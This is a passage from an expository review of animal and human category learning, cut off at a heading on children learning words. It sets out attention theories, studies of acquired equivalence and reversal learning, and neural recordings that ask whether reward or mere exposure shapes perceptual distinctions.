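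This can happen without any change in attention. In some theories, cues compete, and a cue gains less strength when the cues around it already predict the outcome. This competition can also explain *blocking*. If an animal has learned to rely on one cue, and a second cue then always accompanies it, the animal learns less about the second. In the clustered wood, a forager who already relied on smooth skin would learn little about the value of redness, even though the two nearly always go together. This counts against a simple structure-first view, which predicts that she would learn the whole bundle. She might still have noticed that smooth berries are red, since blocking concerns what she expects from the colour.

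An animal with no earlier training may use only one of two equally useful cues. Reynolds (1961), in *Attention in the Pigeon*, rewarded two pigeons for pecking at a white triangle on a red background but not at a white circle on a green one. He then showed each shape and each colour separately. One bird pecked mainly at the triangle and the other mainly at red. Either feature was enough to get the food, so the reward explains why each bird used a feature that worked, but not why they used different ones.

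Birds also neglect features when doing so makes them less accurate. Lea and Wills (2008), in *Use of multiple dimensions in learned discriminations*, review experiments in which a picture belonged to the rewarded category if enough of its features were right, so a bird had to use all the dimensions to be correct every time. In one experiment with five dimensions, colour quickly came to control the chickens' responses, and the other four had only a marginal effect. The chickens could learn to use each of those four when it was the only one that signalled food.

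Neglecting some features may be reasonable because it saves effort. If a picture belongs to the category when at least three of its five features are right, and all combinations are equally common, a bird that uses only colour will classify about 69% of the pictures correctly. Using more features would improve accuracy but take more effort, as in the rate-distortion calculations for the berries. Other mistakes are harder to justify this way. Rats that had to jump towards one of two doors often kept choosing the same side, although side had nothing to do with food. Relevance clearly influences which cues control behaviour, but animals also have preferences that can take a long time to overcome.

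### Two rules for attention

Psychologists have used the word "attention" loosely to explain such results. In *Blocking the Acquisition of Stimulus Control in Operant Discrimination Learning*, vom Saal (1967) found the word used in at least five ways in the literature on animal discrimination. Two later theories defined attention as a number that determines how quickly an animal learns about a cue, but they differ on what makes that number rise.

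Let V_A be the strength of the association between cue A and food, and let λ be 1 when food comes and 0 when it does not. Mackintosh (1975), in *A Theory of Attention*, proposed that the association changes on each trial by

ΔV_A = α_A θ(λ − V_A)

Here θ is a fixed learning rate and α_A is the attention that the animal gives to A. The rest of the theory concerns how α_A changes. If V_X is the combined strength of the other cues present, then

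α_A rises if |λ − V_A| < |λ − V_X|

α_A falls if |λ − V_A| ≥ |λ − V_X|

Attention to a cue therefore grows when that cue predicts the outcome better than everything else present. Suppose a bird in the mixed wood picks up a smooth, red berry. If we ignore size, the bird associates smooth skin with food at a strength of 0.8 and red at 0.5. The berry is good, which counts as 1, so the prediction error is 0.2 for skin and 0.5 for colour. The bird then attends more to skin and less to colour. If this change extends from particular cues to whole dimensions, it explains why shifts within a dimension are easier than shifts between dimensions.

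Pearce and Hall (1980), in *A Model for Pavlovian Learning*, proposed nearly the opposite. For them, attention to a cue depends on how surprising the outcome was the last time the cue appeared:

α_A = |λ − ΣV|, taken from the previous trial with A

ΔV_A = S_A α_A λ

ΣV is the combined prediction from all the cues present, and S_A is the salience of A, which depends on its intensity. The second equation applies when the outcome, such as food, occurs. If the cues together predict food with a strength of 0.9, attention to each cue drops to 0.1 when food comes and rises to 0.9 when it doesn't. An animal thus learns faster about cues whose consequences are uncertain than about cues it already understands.

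Pearce and Hall came to this idea through a 1978 experiment with an unexpected result. They were trying to demonstrate acquired distinctiveness in rats, using a method called conditioned suppression. A rat working for food slows down or stops when it detects a signal for shock, and how much it slows down measures how strongly it expects the shock. One group learned that a shock followed cue A but did not follow A and B together. A control group learned a discrimination between two other cues. Both groups then received shocks after A and B together. Pearce and Hall expected the first group to learn this faster, because A and B had already been relevant, but it learned more slowly.

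Neither rule covers all the evidence. The Pearce-Hall rule does not explain why shifts within a dimension are easier, since mastering the first task should reduce attention to both dimensions. Mackintosh's rule does not easily explain the slow learning in the 1978 experiment, where the cues had been good predictors. Hall later accepted that some findings, including some of his own, seemed to require an increase in attention to cues with consistent consequences.

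As accounts of relevance, the rules conflict less than they seem to. Under the Pearce-Hall rule, V_A stays high after α_A has dropped. A forager who has learned that smooth berries are good will keep choosing them, although she no longer learns much from each one. Hall distinguished between a cue's *associability*, how readily an animal learns something new about it, and its *salience*, how strongly it registers. Relevance could keep a distinction in use while making its further consequences slower to learn.

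Mackintosh's rule also leaves out cues that matter only in combination. Suppose that red smooth berries and yellow rough ones are good to eat, while red rough and yellow smooth ones are bad. Half of the berries of each colour are good, so colour alone gives no information about food, and neither does skin. But a bird that knows a berry's skin can tell from its colour whether it is good. Colour and skin are therefore both relevant to the solution, though neither is correlated with reward. Size is also uncorrelated with reward, but it is irrelevant.

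Mackintosh's formula, applied to single features, gives red, smooth and large each an association of about 0.5, so none of them should gain more attention than the others. George and Pearce (1999) concluded the opposite in *Acquired Distinctiveness Is Controlled by Stimulus Relevance Not Correlation with Reward*. On their view, colour and skin should become more distinctive in such a task and size should not. This supports a more exact form of the relevance-first view, in which a distinction can gain attention because it helps to solve a problem in combination with another. George and Oltean used the same pattern of categories in experiments with people, and their results also favoured attention to the relevant dimensions.

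### Learning from exposure alone

In the experiments described so far, every animal had a reward or a shock to learn about. Gibson and Walk (1956) kept geometrical shapes that signalled nothing in the home cages of infant rats for a long time. When the rats later had to choose between the same shapes for food, they learned faster than rats that had not lived with them. Hall at first suspected that exposure helped only while the nervous system was developing. In 1979, he exposed some rats to shapes between 40 and 80 days of age and others between 120 and 160 days, and both groups benefited.

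This is strong evidence against the claim that animals learn only the distinctions that matter to them, since the rats could not use the shapes to get food until after the exposure ended.

The result is also odd, because exposure usually makes later learning slower. An animal that has often heard a tone without consequence takes longer to learn that the tone signals food or shock, an effect called *latent inhibition*. George (2020), in *Pre-exposure along a continuum*, found both effects with simple sounds. Exposure to one sound slowed later conditioning to it, but made it easier for the animals to learn to tell apart two other sounds, one higher in pitch and one lower. This may be because the animals became slower to learn about what these two sounds had in common, so their behaviour depended more on the differences.

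But latent inhibition cannot explain why the order of exposure matters. In 1995, Symonds and Hall gave rats two drinks, AX and BX, which shared the flavour X but also had distinctive flavours, A and B. Some rats had the two drinks alternately, while others had the same amount of each in separate blocks. All the rats then had AX followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill, so they avoided AX afterwards. The rats that had alternated between the drinks were less inclined to avoid BX than those that had them in blocks. Alternation had helped them tell the drinks apart, as one would expect if rats learn by comparing similar things.

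Hall proposed a mechanism for this in 2003. Each time an animal tastes a flavour, the flavour loses some salience through habituation, the process by which a repeated stimulus comes to have less effect. But when something reminds the animal of an absent flavour, that flavour regains salience. A rat that alternates between BX and X alone will be reminded of B whenever it tastes X alone. B should therefore stay salient, while a flavour C that the rat tastes with X only in a separate block should lose salience.

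Hall, Blair and Artigas tested this in 2006 by presenting the flavours one after the other. One group of rats tasted X and then B, which should make X a reminder of B. Another group tasted B and then X, which should not. Both groups also tasted X alone on alternate trials, and tasted C with X in a separate block. Once all the rats had learned to avoid X, only those in the first group drank noticeably more of a mixture of B and X. B had apparently remained salient enough to interfere with their aversion to X.

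However, exposure does not always make things easier to distinguish. Robinson, Whitt and Jones made two stimuli familiar to one group and only the second stimulus familiar to another. After conditioning with the first stimulus, the group familiar with both transferred more of its response to the second. Familiarity may have acted as a feature the two stimuli shared, although the difference could also be due to reduced transfer in the other group.

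These results support part of the structure-first view, since animals can learn from the way stimuli occur without being rewarded for telling them apart. But the experimenter arranged the contrast that the rats responded to, and the same flavours became more or less distinct depending on their order, so the rats were not just discovering clusters that already existed among the alternating drinks.

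### Categories that share a consequence

Pigeons can learn categories that look natural to people. Urcuioli's *Categorization & Acquired Equivalence* reviews experiments in which Wasserman and his colleagues showed pigeons photographs of cats, flowers, cars and chairs. To get food, a bird had to peck a different key for each category. The birds learned to do this and chose the correct keys for photographs they had never seen. But birds that had seen only one picture from each category in training chose at random when they saw new ones, while birds that had seen twelve did very well.

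In a second task, the experimenters assigned pictures to the four keys without regard to category, so that one flower might require the top left key and another the bottom right. Birds learned these *pseudo-categories* more slowly and less accurately than real categories. In another experiment, they assigned some flowers to one key and the rest to a second, and split the cats between the other two keys. When a bird made a mistake with a flower, it most often chose the key for the other flowers, so flowers looked similar to the pigeons even when confusing them meant losing food.

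A structure-first account fits the evidence up to this point well. Wasserman and DeVolder (1993), in *Similarity- and Nonsimilarity-Based Conceptualization in Children and Pigeons*, suggested that in such cases reward reveals concepts the learner already has. But they argued that when the members of a category do not look alike, reward can produce a new concept. To test that claim, an experimenter needs to show that the animal has connected the members with each other, not just memorised what to do with each one.

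In *Non-Similarity-Based Conceptualization in Pigeons via Secondary or Mediated Generalization*, Wasserman, DeVolder and Coppage (1992) trained and tested pigeons in three steps. First, the pigeons learned to make the same response to two classes of picture that look nothing alike, such as cars and chairs, and a different response to other pictures. Next, they learned a new response to only one of the two classes, say the cars. Finally, the experimenters showed them chairs with the new responses available, and the pigeons tended to make the one they had learned for cars.

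The pigeons had never earned food for that response to a chair. During the test, the experimenters rewarded whichever response the birds made, so the birds could not learn the answer from the test. Cars and chairs had become equivalent for the pigeons because both had required the same response. This acquired equivalence does not mean the pigeons could no longer tell a car from a chair.

A shared outcome can have the same effect. In 1989, Honey and Hall trained two groups of rats with three cues, A, B and C. Both groups received food after B and nothing after A. The first group received nothing after C, while the second received food. All the rats then learned that C signalled a shock. Afterwards, they were more afraid of the cue that had previously shared C's outcome, which was A in the first group and B in the second. C's resemblance to A or B could not explain this difference, because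 the cues were the same for both groups.

Pigeons show similar transfer between cues that have led to the same kind of reward. In a 1990 experiment, Urcuioli gave them food after some correct choices and only the sight of the lit feeder after others. He then paired two new cues with these outcomes. When he put the new cues into the original task, the birds chose as accurately as they did with the old ones. The outcome that follows a cue can thus be a criterion of relevance that connects a colour with a shape.

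### Reversing a whole set

In *Formation of Equivalence Sets in Pigeons*, Vaughan (1988) found another way to create categories without relying on appearance. Jitsumori, Siemann and colleagues describe his method in *A New Approach to the Formation of Equivalence Classes in Pigeons*. He arbitrarily divided 40 slides of trees into two sets of 20, and pigeons got food for pecking at slides from only one of the sets. After some sessions he switched which set brought food, and he repeated this switch many times.

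Pigeons saw slides from two sets whose values were repeatedly reversed. They did badly after the early reversals, but Goodman (2011), in *Same/Different Reversal Learning in Pigeons (Columba livia)*, notes that their accuracy gradually improved. Eventually, after seeing just a few slides from a set, they changed their responses to the rest. All the slides showed trees, so the birds could not have told the sets apart by looking for two kinds of picture. The slides in a set shared only their changing value.

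An important weakness of the method is that a pigeon could do well without associating any slide with the others. With enough practice, it might learn 40 separate responses, and learn to reverse all of them when food stops coming where it used to. If so, it would need many reversals to learn to do the same with new slides.

Hosokawa, Honda and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral evidence for the use of functional categories during group reversal task*, tested this with two Japanese monkeys. In the basic task, a monkey saw eight abstract pictures, one at a time in a varying order. Orange juice followed four of them and concentrated salt water followed the other four. The correct response was to lick the spout for juice and not to lick when salt water was coming. From time to time, the experimenters swapped the outcomes of all eight pictures without warning.

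On the first trial after a swap, the monkey always expected juice and got salt water, so it made a mistake. One monkey then responded correctly to all seven remaining pictures in 87% of sessions, and the other did so in 91%. Reaching this level took more than 200 training sessions with the same sets of pictures.

The monkeys also adapted quickly with pictures they had never seen before. They took about two and a half rounds, on average, to learn which outcome followed each of eight new pictures. After the first swap, they needed averages of 2.4 and 2.0 rounds to get every picture right. Two was the best possible result, because they were bound to make at least one mistake in the first round. Months of practice with one set of pictures had evidently taught them something they could use with other sets.

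Hosokawa and colleagues then used sets of up to 20 new pictures. The monkeys took longer to learn the larger sets at first, but the number of pictures had no significant effect on their accuracy just after a swap. The experimenters argued that reversing many separate associations should be harder than reversing a few, whereas the size of a category should not matter. Their argument is plausible, but the data come from only 23 sessions with one monkey and 14 with the other, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

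Hosokawa and colleagues acknowledge that a monkey could also succeed without categories. It might remember the last outcome for each picture and follow a general rule that one unexpected taste of salt water means doing the opposite from then on. This rule would work for new pictures and sets of any size, and the monkey would not have to connect the pictures that went with juice to each other.

A final experiment varied how much the monkeys practised before the swap. When the swap came as soon as a monkey had got all eight pictures right, the two monkeys needed an average of 3.8 and 4.3 rounds to recover. After four more rounds of practice, both needed only two. Hosokawa and colleagues inferred that the monkeys learned about pictures individually and combined them into categories soon afterwards. But extra practice should also strengthen the memory of each picture, which would make it easier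 to reverse every response.

One could decide between these explanations by teaching the monkeys an entirely new response to one picture and testing whether they transferred it to the others. A rule for doing the opposite would not help them do this. The pigeons' transfer of a new response from cars to chairs is therefore better evidence of a category than the monkeys' quick reversals, although the reversals look more impressive.

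### How one thing could stand in for another

In 1939, Clark Hull asked how a stimulus could produce a response that the animal had never learned to make to it. He proposed that two stimuli might both produce the same reaction inside the animal, and that a response learned to one could transfer to the other through this shared reaction. This is now called *mediated generalisation*. It resembles James's idea that wines become easier to tell apart when they call up different names, except that here a shared associate makes things more alike.

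Urcuioli explains how this would work in pigeons. After a red light or a circle, a pigeon must choose vertical stripes to get food. After a green light or a dot, it must choose horizontal stripes. With practice, red and the circle both make it anticipate vertical. The pigeon then learns to choose blue after red, and yellow after green. During this training, red still makes it anticipate vertical, so it also learns to choose blue when it anticipates vertical. When it later sees the circle, it anticipates vertical and chooses blue.

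This explanation only works if the bird learns to anticipate vertical before it learns about blue. Otherwise, nothing would connect blue to the circle. Urcuioli tested this by giving two groups of pigeons the same training in opposite orders.

| Stage | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red or circle: vertical. Green or dot: horizontal | Red: blue. Green: yellow |
| 2 | Red: blue. Green: yellow | Red or circle: vertical. Green or dot: horizontal |
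| Test | Circle or dot, with a choice of blue or yellow | Circle or dot, with a choice of blue or yellow |

In the test, some of the six birds in each group got food for choices that fitted the expected categories, such as blue after the circle, and the others got food for the opposite choices. If the birds had formed no categories, both kinds of test should have started at about 50% correct. Over the first 20 trials, the birds that got food for the fitting choices scored well above 50%, while the others scored at chance or worse. Both groups showed this difference. Anticipation of the stripes could explain the first group's performance but not the second's.

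Urcuioli speculated that the circle might instead remind a bird of red, because both had been paired with vertical. The second group had already learned to choose blue after red, so being reminded of red would be enough for those birds to choose blue after the circle. If he is right, a pigeon's category might consist of links between its members, with no need for a common response.

Pigeons form these categories only under fairly narrow conditions. Urcuioli and his colleagues found no transfer when birds learned about red and the circle in separate phases. Both cues led to vertical, and so had the same use, but the birds did not group them. Bhatt and Wasserman (1989) trained pigeons to classify 48 pictures and then taught them new responses to four of these. When tested on the other 44, the birds mostly kept to their original responses. In the successful 1992 experiment, by contrast, the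 birds learned the new response to a whole class of pictures.

Longer chains of connections are difficult for pigeons too. Jitsumori and colleagues used repeated reversals to teach four birds that pattern A went with B, C with D, A with C, and B with D. They then tested two connections they had not taught, A with D and B with C. Two of the four birds showed one of these connections, and none showed both.

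Even when the transfer succeeds, birds often respond less accurately than they do to the cues from training. Urcuioli attributes this to the birds still noticing the difference between a circle and a red light. They may have learned to choose blue after red specifically, as well as after anything grouped with red. A shared consequence gives them a new way to group the two cues, but they can still tell the cues apart when a task requires it.

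## Brain recordings during category learning

Brain recordings reveal distinctions that don't show in an animal's behaviour. They also let researchers show two groups the same stimuli, make one difference between them useful to only one group, and compare whose neurons change.

To measure how well a neuron separates two stimuli, researchers often use an index called *d′*:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / ((σ₁ + σ₂) / 2)

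Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average responses to the two stimuli, and σ₁ and σ₂ are how much those responses vary from trial to trial. To analyze many neurons at once, researchers train a *decoder*, a program that guesses from their activity which stimulus was present. If it guesses better than chance, the activity contains information about the difference between the stimuli, though the brain may not be using it.

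### The same sounds, put to different uses

In 2006, Daniel Polley, Elizabeth Steinberg and Michael Merzenich trained rats on the same set of tones, which varied in pitch and loudness. Some rats had to respond to a certain range of pitch and others to a certain range of loudness. In the rats trained on pitch, the part of the auditory cortex that responds to the target pitches grew, while the coding of loudness did not change. In the rats trained on loudness, more neurons became tuned to the target loudness, and the map of pitches was similar to that of untrained rats. Rats that learned more had larger changes in the cortex.

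Exposure can't explain the difference between these groups, because all the trained rats heard the same tones. This is good evidence for the weak form of the relevance-first view, and it concerns the sensory cortex, not just the areas that control decisions.

Luthra, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Category learning drives cortical attentional gain to diagnostic dimensions of perceptual information*, made a similar comparison in people. Participants learned to match unfamiliar sounds to pictures of four aliens. Each sound had a low part and a high part that played together, each made of three short chirps. For two of the aliens, the high chirps shared a pattern, such as a rising pitch, while the low chirps had no pattern in common. For the other two, the low chirps shared a pattern and the high chirps did not. Loudness showed whether an alien was big or small.

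Ninety-five people spent five days learning to identify the aliens and also practised judging size. Of these, 54 became accurate enough to continue, and 49 provided usable brain scans. Another 20 people practised only the size judgment, for one day. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen.

In the identity experts, the parts of the auditory cortex that respond best to high tones were more active when the high chirps identified the alien, and the parts that respond best to low tones were more active when the low chirps did. This pattern persisted when they judged size, for which the chirps didn't matter. The people who had practised only size showed little sign of it.

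This comparison is less well controlled than the one with rats, because the identity experts had heard far more of the sounds. Luthra and colleagues point out that the pattern was stronger in the 17 experts who learned fastest than in 16 who became experts later. Both subgroups had five days of training, so the amount of exposure probably doesn't fully explain the pattern. But the fast learners may already have been better at listening to one band of sound and ignoring another. The scanner sessions also included both tasks, so attention to the chirps could have carried over from the identity task to the size task.

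The experts' pattern partly matched the one that appeared when they deliberately listened to high or low tones. They may therefore have learned a habit of attention that persisted after it stopped being useful, without necessarily becoming able to hear anything new.

People who do the same task may also rely on different features. Braunlich and Love (2018), in *Occipitotemporal Representations Reflect Individual Differences in Conceptual Knowledge*, reanalysed brain scans from two experiments, with 20 and 21 people. They used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to features such as colour and shape, which is the kind of weighting Goodman's argument requires. The more weight a person gave to a feature, the better a decoder could identify it from activity in the visual areas towards the back and underside of the brain.

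Usefulness was not the only influence. In the experiment with 20 people, the decoder identified an object's position 91% of the time but its colour only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The experimenters randomly varied which features were useful to each person, so usefulness is unlikely to explain such a large gap between features.

### When the rule changes

If neurons respond to a difference because it is useful, their responses should change when the animal needs a different distinction. David Freedman and his colleagues tested this in 2001 with computer-generated blends of cats and dogs. Monkeys learned to treat an image as a cat if it was more than half cat, and as a dog otherwise. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in decisions and rules, responded differently to the two categories. The researchers then retrained one monkey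 on new categories that each contained both cats and dogs. Its prefrontal neurons came to respond differently to the new categories and no longer distinguished cats from dogs.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced neural plasticity in monkey TE compared to TEO during learning*, recorded from visual areas while two monkeys learned to sort similar blends. In area TE, which processes complex shapes, responses to cats and dogs grew less alike over five to nine days. Responses to different cats became more alike in both monkeys, and responses to different dogs did so in one of them. TEO, an area one step earlier in visual processing, showed no such change. The changes in TE look like acquired distinctiveness and acquired equivalence at the level of neurons. But the study had no group of monkeys that only looked at the pictures, so some of the change could have come from seeing them repeatedly.

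Reinert, Hübener and colleagues (2021), in *Mouse prefrontal cortex represents learned rules for categorization*, tracked individual neurons while the rule for sorting patterns changed. They trained 11 mice to sort 36 striped patterns that varied in orientation and stripe spacing. At first, only one of these dimensions determined the category. The mice could get a reward by licking for patterns in one category, and had to refrain from licking for the other. Once the mice could apply the rule to new patterns, the experimenters made the other dimension relevant instead.

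In the ten mice whose neurons Reinert and colleagues compared across the whole experiment, the percentage of prefrontal neurons that separated the categories changed as follows:

| Stage | Neurons selective for the categories then in use |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.03% |
| After learning the original rule | 9.8% |
| After learning the new rule | 8.6% |

By the last stage, only 0.07% of the neurons still separated the original categories, which is almost exactly what the strong form of the relevance-first view would predict. However, the recordings came only from the prefrontal cortex, where neurons had not responded to the patterns before training. The mice probably still saw the dimension they ignored throughout the original task, since they learned the new rule, which depended on it, faster than they had learned the original one.

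Some of these neurons may have been responding to the reward or the licking, since only one category led to either. After the rule changed, neurons that had responded to the rewarded category tended to respond to the new rewarded category. Those that had responded to the unrewarded category lost their selectivity, and different neurons began responding to the new unrewarded category. To distinguish the effect of category from that of reward, Reinert and colleagues taught nine mice a version in which both categories could bring a reward, one for licking right and the other for licking left. Some neurons still distinguished the categories, so reward and licking do not account for all of the selectivity.

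People can switch between categories much faster. In *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required by the task*, Poncet, Batziou and Chakravarthi (2025) showed 20 students photographs of birds, other animals and vehicles. In some blocks the students decided whether each picture showed an animal, and in others whether it showed a bird. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). No picture appeared twice, so a decoder trained on the recordings could not succeed by recognising individual pictures. The analysis used recordings from 17 of the students.

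In the bird task, a decoder could tell birds from other animals from about 140 milliseconds after a picture appeared. In the animal task, where birds and other animals required the same answer, it could barely tell them apart, and only at around 360 milliseconds. The difference between the tasks became reliable at about 245 milliseconds. But Poncet and colleagues also found that the average electrical responses to birds and other animals differed from about 125 milliseconds in both tasks. The brain therefore seems to register the difference early whether or not the task requires it, and then to amplify it when the task does.

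Poncet and colleagues checked whether the decoder was detecting preparations to press different keys, since birds and other animals required different keys in the bird task but the same key in the animal task. Vehicles and non-bird animals required different keys in the animal task and the same key in the bird task, but the decoder separated them equally well in both.

Someone looking for birds gains nothing by distinguishing a dog from a car, since neither is a bird, yet their brain activity distinguished the two as well as it did when the task required it. This fits poorly with the relevance-first view. In the bird task, though, the patterns that separated dogs from cars were less stable over time. Poncet and colleagues suggest that task demands may alter the representation only of similar things, such as birds and other animals, while very different things remain distinct whatever a person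 is doing.

### Learning without reward

In most of these studies, people or animals performed a task, and researchers have usually attributed the neural changes to learning it. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, tested this assumption by exposing some mice to the same stimuli without a task.

Each mouse ran on a floating ball, with its head held still, in front of screens displaying virtual corridors four metres long. The walls of each corridor showed part of a photograph of a natural texture, such as leaves in one and circles in the other. The corridors appeared in random order.

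The mice in the task group were thirsty. In one corridor, a sound at a random point signalled that water was available, while in the other the same sound played but there was no water. After about two weeks, the mice licked in anticipation in the rewarded corridor and much less in the other. The mice in the unrewarded group ran through the same corridors for similar periods and heard the same sounds, but they weren't thirsty and never received water. A control group ran through corridors with striped walls. The corridors moved at a fixed speed whenever a mouse was running fast enough, so that all the mice had similar visual experience.

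Zhong and colleagues recorded between about 20,000 and 90,000 neurons at a time. The main comparison was between four task mice, nine unrewarded mice and three mice from the striped corridors. A neuron counted as selective if its d′ for the two textured corridors was at least 0.3 in either direction. After training, many more neurons were selective in the medial visual areas, which are nearer the midline of the brain than the primary visual cortex. The increase was similar in the task mice and the unrewarded mice, but did not occur in the mice from the striped corridors. In the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, the proportion of selective neurons hardly changed.

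The researchers then added an unrewarded corridor whose walls showed a different part of the leaf photograph. The task mice licked there at first, as if it were the original leaf corridor, but eventually stopped. The unrewarded mice had no reason to tell the two leaf corridors apart, but in both groups, neurons in the medial areas became better at separating them than in mice without this experience.

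This is strong evidence against the claim that brains keep only useful distinctions, but it doesn't fit a simple structure-first view either. Exposure made the representations of the two leaf corridors more distinct, even though both corridors belonged to the same cluster. Even in mice with no experience of the corridors, neural activity was more alike for two leaf corridors than for leaves and circles. The mice therefore started with a sense of which textures were similar, and experience taught them to tell apart members of the same group.

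One signal did depend on reward, and only the task mice developed it. Some neurons in the anterior visual areas, further forward in the brain, became active in the rewarded corridor and stopped firing when water arrived. This activity began several seconds before a mouse first licked, so it was probably not just a result of licking. When the second leaf corridor was new, these neurons were more active on trials when the mouse licked there than when it did not. Neurons in the medial areas showed no such difference. Zhong and colleagues interpret the anterior signal as a prediction of reward.

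If exposure had improved the visual representation, it should also have made later learning faster. To test this, Zhong and colleagues trained 23 more mice to lick for water in one of two textured corridors. Eleven had already spent ten days running through those corridors without reward, seven had spent the same time in striped corridors, and five had no such experience. The mice that had already seen the textures generally learned much faster, although after five days of training all three groups discriminated well between the corridors. Gibson and Walk's rats had likewise benefited from seeing shapes in their home cages.

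In *Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning*, Schmid, Haziq and colleagues (2024) found a similar benefit with sounds. Mice had to choose one of two ports according to whether a sound rose or fell in pitch. Some also heard about 3,600 of these sounds a day in their home cages, either before the main training or between sessions. Both schedules made learning faster. The main comparison included only the faster learners in each group, but the slower ones showed a similar trend. After three more weeks of practice, the mice without exposure had caught up.

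The main comparison in the experiment by Zhong and colleagues included only four task mice, so a moderate effect of reward on the medial areas could have gone undetected. The mice also saw very little besides the stimuli being studied. A mouse in a field encounters many more differences, and it may not learn all of them as thoroughly as these mice learned two or three corridors.

### A visual cortex that changed only with reward

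Henschke, Dylda and colleagues (2020) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex*. They measured how neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice responded to striped patterns at four orientations. They then showed the mice just one of these patterns for 15 minutes a day on five days and repeated the measurements. Each group had nine mice.

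| Experience over the five days | Change in the share of neurons selective for the repeated pattern |
|---|---|
| No pattern | None |
| Pattern on a single screen, no reward | Decrease |
| Pattern on the walls of a virtual corridor, no reward | None |
| Same corridor, with water for licking in the right place | Increase |
| Corridor moving independently of the mouse, with water for licking in the right place | Increase |
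| Corridor moving independently of the mouse, with water at random | Increase |
| Corridor moving independently of the mouse, no reward | None |

Reward seems to have been essential here, but the pattern did not have to be useful to the mice. The mice that received water at random did not have to do anything with the pattern, and they would have gained nothing by telling it apart from another orientation. The pattern only had to be present when water arrived. This counts against treating reward and relevance as the same thing.

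In a further experiment, five mice ran through two corridors that had different patterns but led to the same reward. The proportion of neurons that responded to only one corridor rose from 13% to 29%, which suggests that a shared outcome does not always make representations more alike. The corridors also differed in length, though, so knowing which one they were in may have helped the mice to anticipate the reward.

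The rewarded mice, which were thirsty, also spent about 80% of the time running, compared with 34% for the unrewarded mice. Running affects activity in the visual cortex. Among mice with the same kind of reward, those that ran more did not show larger changes, which suggests that running was not the direct cause. But Henschke and colleagues accept that running may have helped the mice learn to associate the pattern with the reward.

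### Why the two mouse studies disagree

The two groups' results differ partly because they recorded different brain areas. Zhong and colleagues found the largest effects of exposure in the medial areas, which Henschke and colleagues did not record. In the primary visual cortex, neither group found that unrewarded exposure increased the proportion of selective neurons. Their results still differ on reward, which increased this proportion for Henschke and colleagues but made little difference for Zhong and colleagues.

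The stimuli may also matter. In Henschke and colleagues' unrewarded corridors, mice saw a single pattern and had nothing to compare it to. Zhong and colleagues' mice alternated between two textures, and alternation also helped rats tell similar drinks apart in Symonds and Hall's experiments. Natural textures contain many features that mice could learn, whereas neurons in the primary visual cortex are already good at detecting the orientation of stripes.

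The unrewarded mice in the earlier study also had less experience. They had five 15-minute sessions, and a mouse that ran 34% of the time would have been running for only about 25 of those 75 minutes. Zhong and colleagues trained their mice to run steadily before the experiment began, and the exposure lasted much longer.

The researchers also looked for changes in different settings. Zhong and colleagues tested their mice in the virtual corridors, while Henschke and colleagues made their before-and-after measurements with patterns on a single screen. In the Henschke group's experiment with two corridors, only a small minority of neurons were selective in both settings, even after training. Exposure without reward could therefore have changed how neurons responded in the corridor without affecting the measurements on the screen. This would not explain the decrease in the mice that saw the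 pattern on the screen throughout, which looks more like habituation.

The same question about reward has come up in research on monkeys. To recognise an object, a monkey has to treat very different images of it as equivalent, such as when it appears in different places. This ability is called object invariance. One theory is that the brain learns it from timing, because images that follow each other closely usually come from the same object. Nuo Li and James DiCarlo tested this by swapping one object for another while a monkey's eyes were moving towards it. After enough swaps, neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, which includes TE, began to confuse the two objects at that position.

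The monkeys in these experiments were earning rewards, so they might have needed reward to learn even if it did not determine what they learned. In 2012, Li and DiCarlo varied the size and timing of the rewards and found that the neurons changed at the same rate, so the monkeys probably did not need a reward for each pairing of images. But they were still working for rewards, which may have kept them alert. The unrewarded mice of Zhong and colleagues are a better test of learning without reward, although they were learning to distinguish textures, not to recognise objects in different positions.

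### Whether exposure builds and reward selects

Perhaps mice learn visual distinctions through exposure alone, and reward determines which ones they act on. A mouse that often runs past leaves and circles would come to represent both in detail, and a reward would only have to connect one of them with licking. This would explain why the medial areas changed with or without reward, why the prediction signal appeared only in rewarded mice, and why exposure made later learning faster. It also fits the mice that switched rules, since their prefrontal neurons could have used whichever visual distinction the current rule required.

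Schmid and colleagues explored a similar idea with artificial neural networks. A network with a single layer of adjustable connections did not benefit from exposure to sounds before training. The networks that best matched the mice had early layers that learned from the sounds alone and later layers that learned from feedback. Exposure helped because it made the sounds easier to separate before feedback began.

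But reward can't only select among distinctions that the sensory areas are supposed to supply, because an animal's task or rewards can also change those areas. Rats trained on pitch and rats trained on loudness heard the same tones, yet their auditory cortices ended up different. In the mice studied by Henschke and colleagues, reward increased the number of selective neurons in the visual cortex.

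Macedo-Lima, McCollum and Caras (2026), in *Perceptual training selectively strengthens top-down signaling to sensory cortex*, found a possible route for this influence. They trained gerbils to detect increasingly faint fluctuations in the loudness of a noise. As the gerbils improved, signals from a frontal area to the auditory cortex grew stronger after correct detections and reflected the size of the fluctuations more clearly. Signals from the same frontal area to the visual cortex did not change with training. Each comparison included eight gerbils. The recordings show that training can change signaling to the sensory cortex that a task depends on, but they do not establish that the stronger signals caused the improvement.

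The number of competing dimensions may explain why exposure was enough in one experiment but not in others. The mice in Zhong and colleagues' experiment could use any visible difference between whole textures to tell two corridors apart, so the rewarded mice had no irrelevant dimension to learn to neglect. The rats in the 2006 experiment heard tones that varied in pitch and loudness, only one of which mattered to each rat. Exposure may be enough to separate a few familiar scenes, while the animal's task determines which dimensions it represents most precisely when there are several.

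The striped patterns used by Reinert and colleagues could be used to test this. One group of mice could earn water by sorting the patterns by orientation and another by sorting them by stripe spacing, while a third only watched. All three groups would see each pattern equally often. If exposure alone shapes the visual areas, neurons in the medial visual areas should become equally good at distinguishing patterns along both dimensions in every group, and only the prefrontal neurons should differ between groups. If usefulness also shapes the visual areas, the medial neurons should become more selective for the dimension that earned the mouse water.

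## Studies of children learning words

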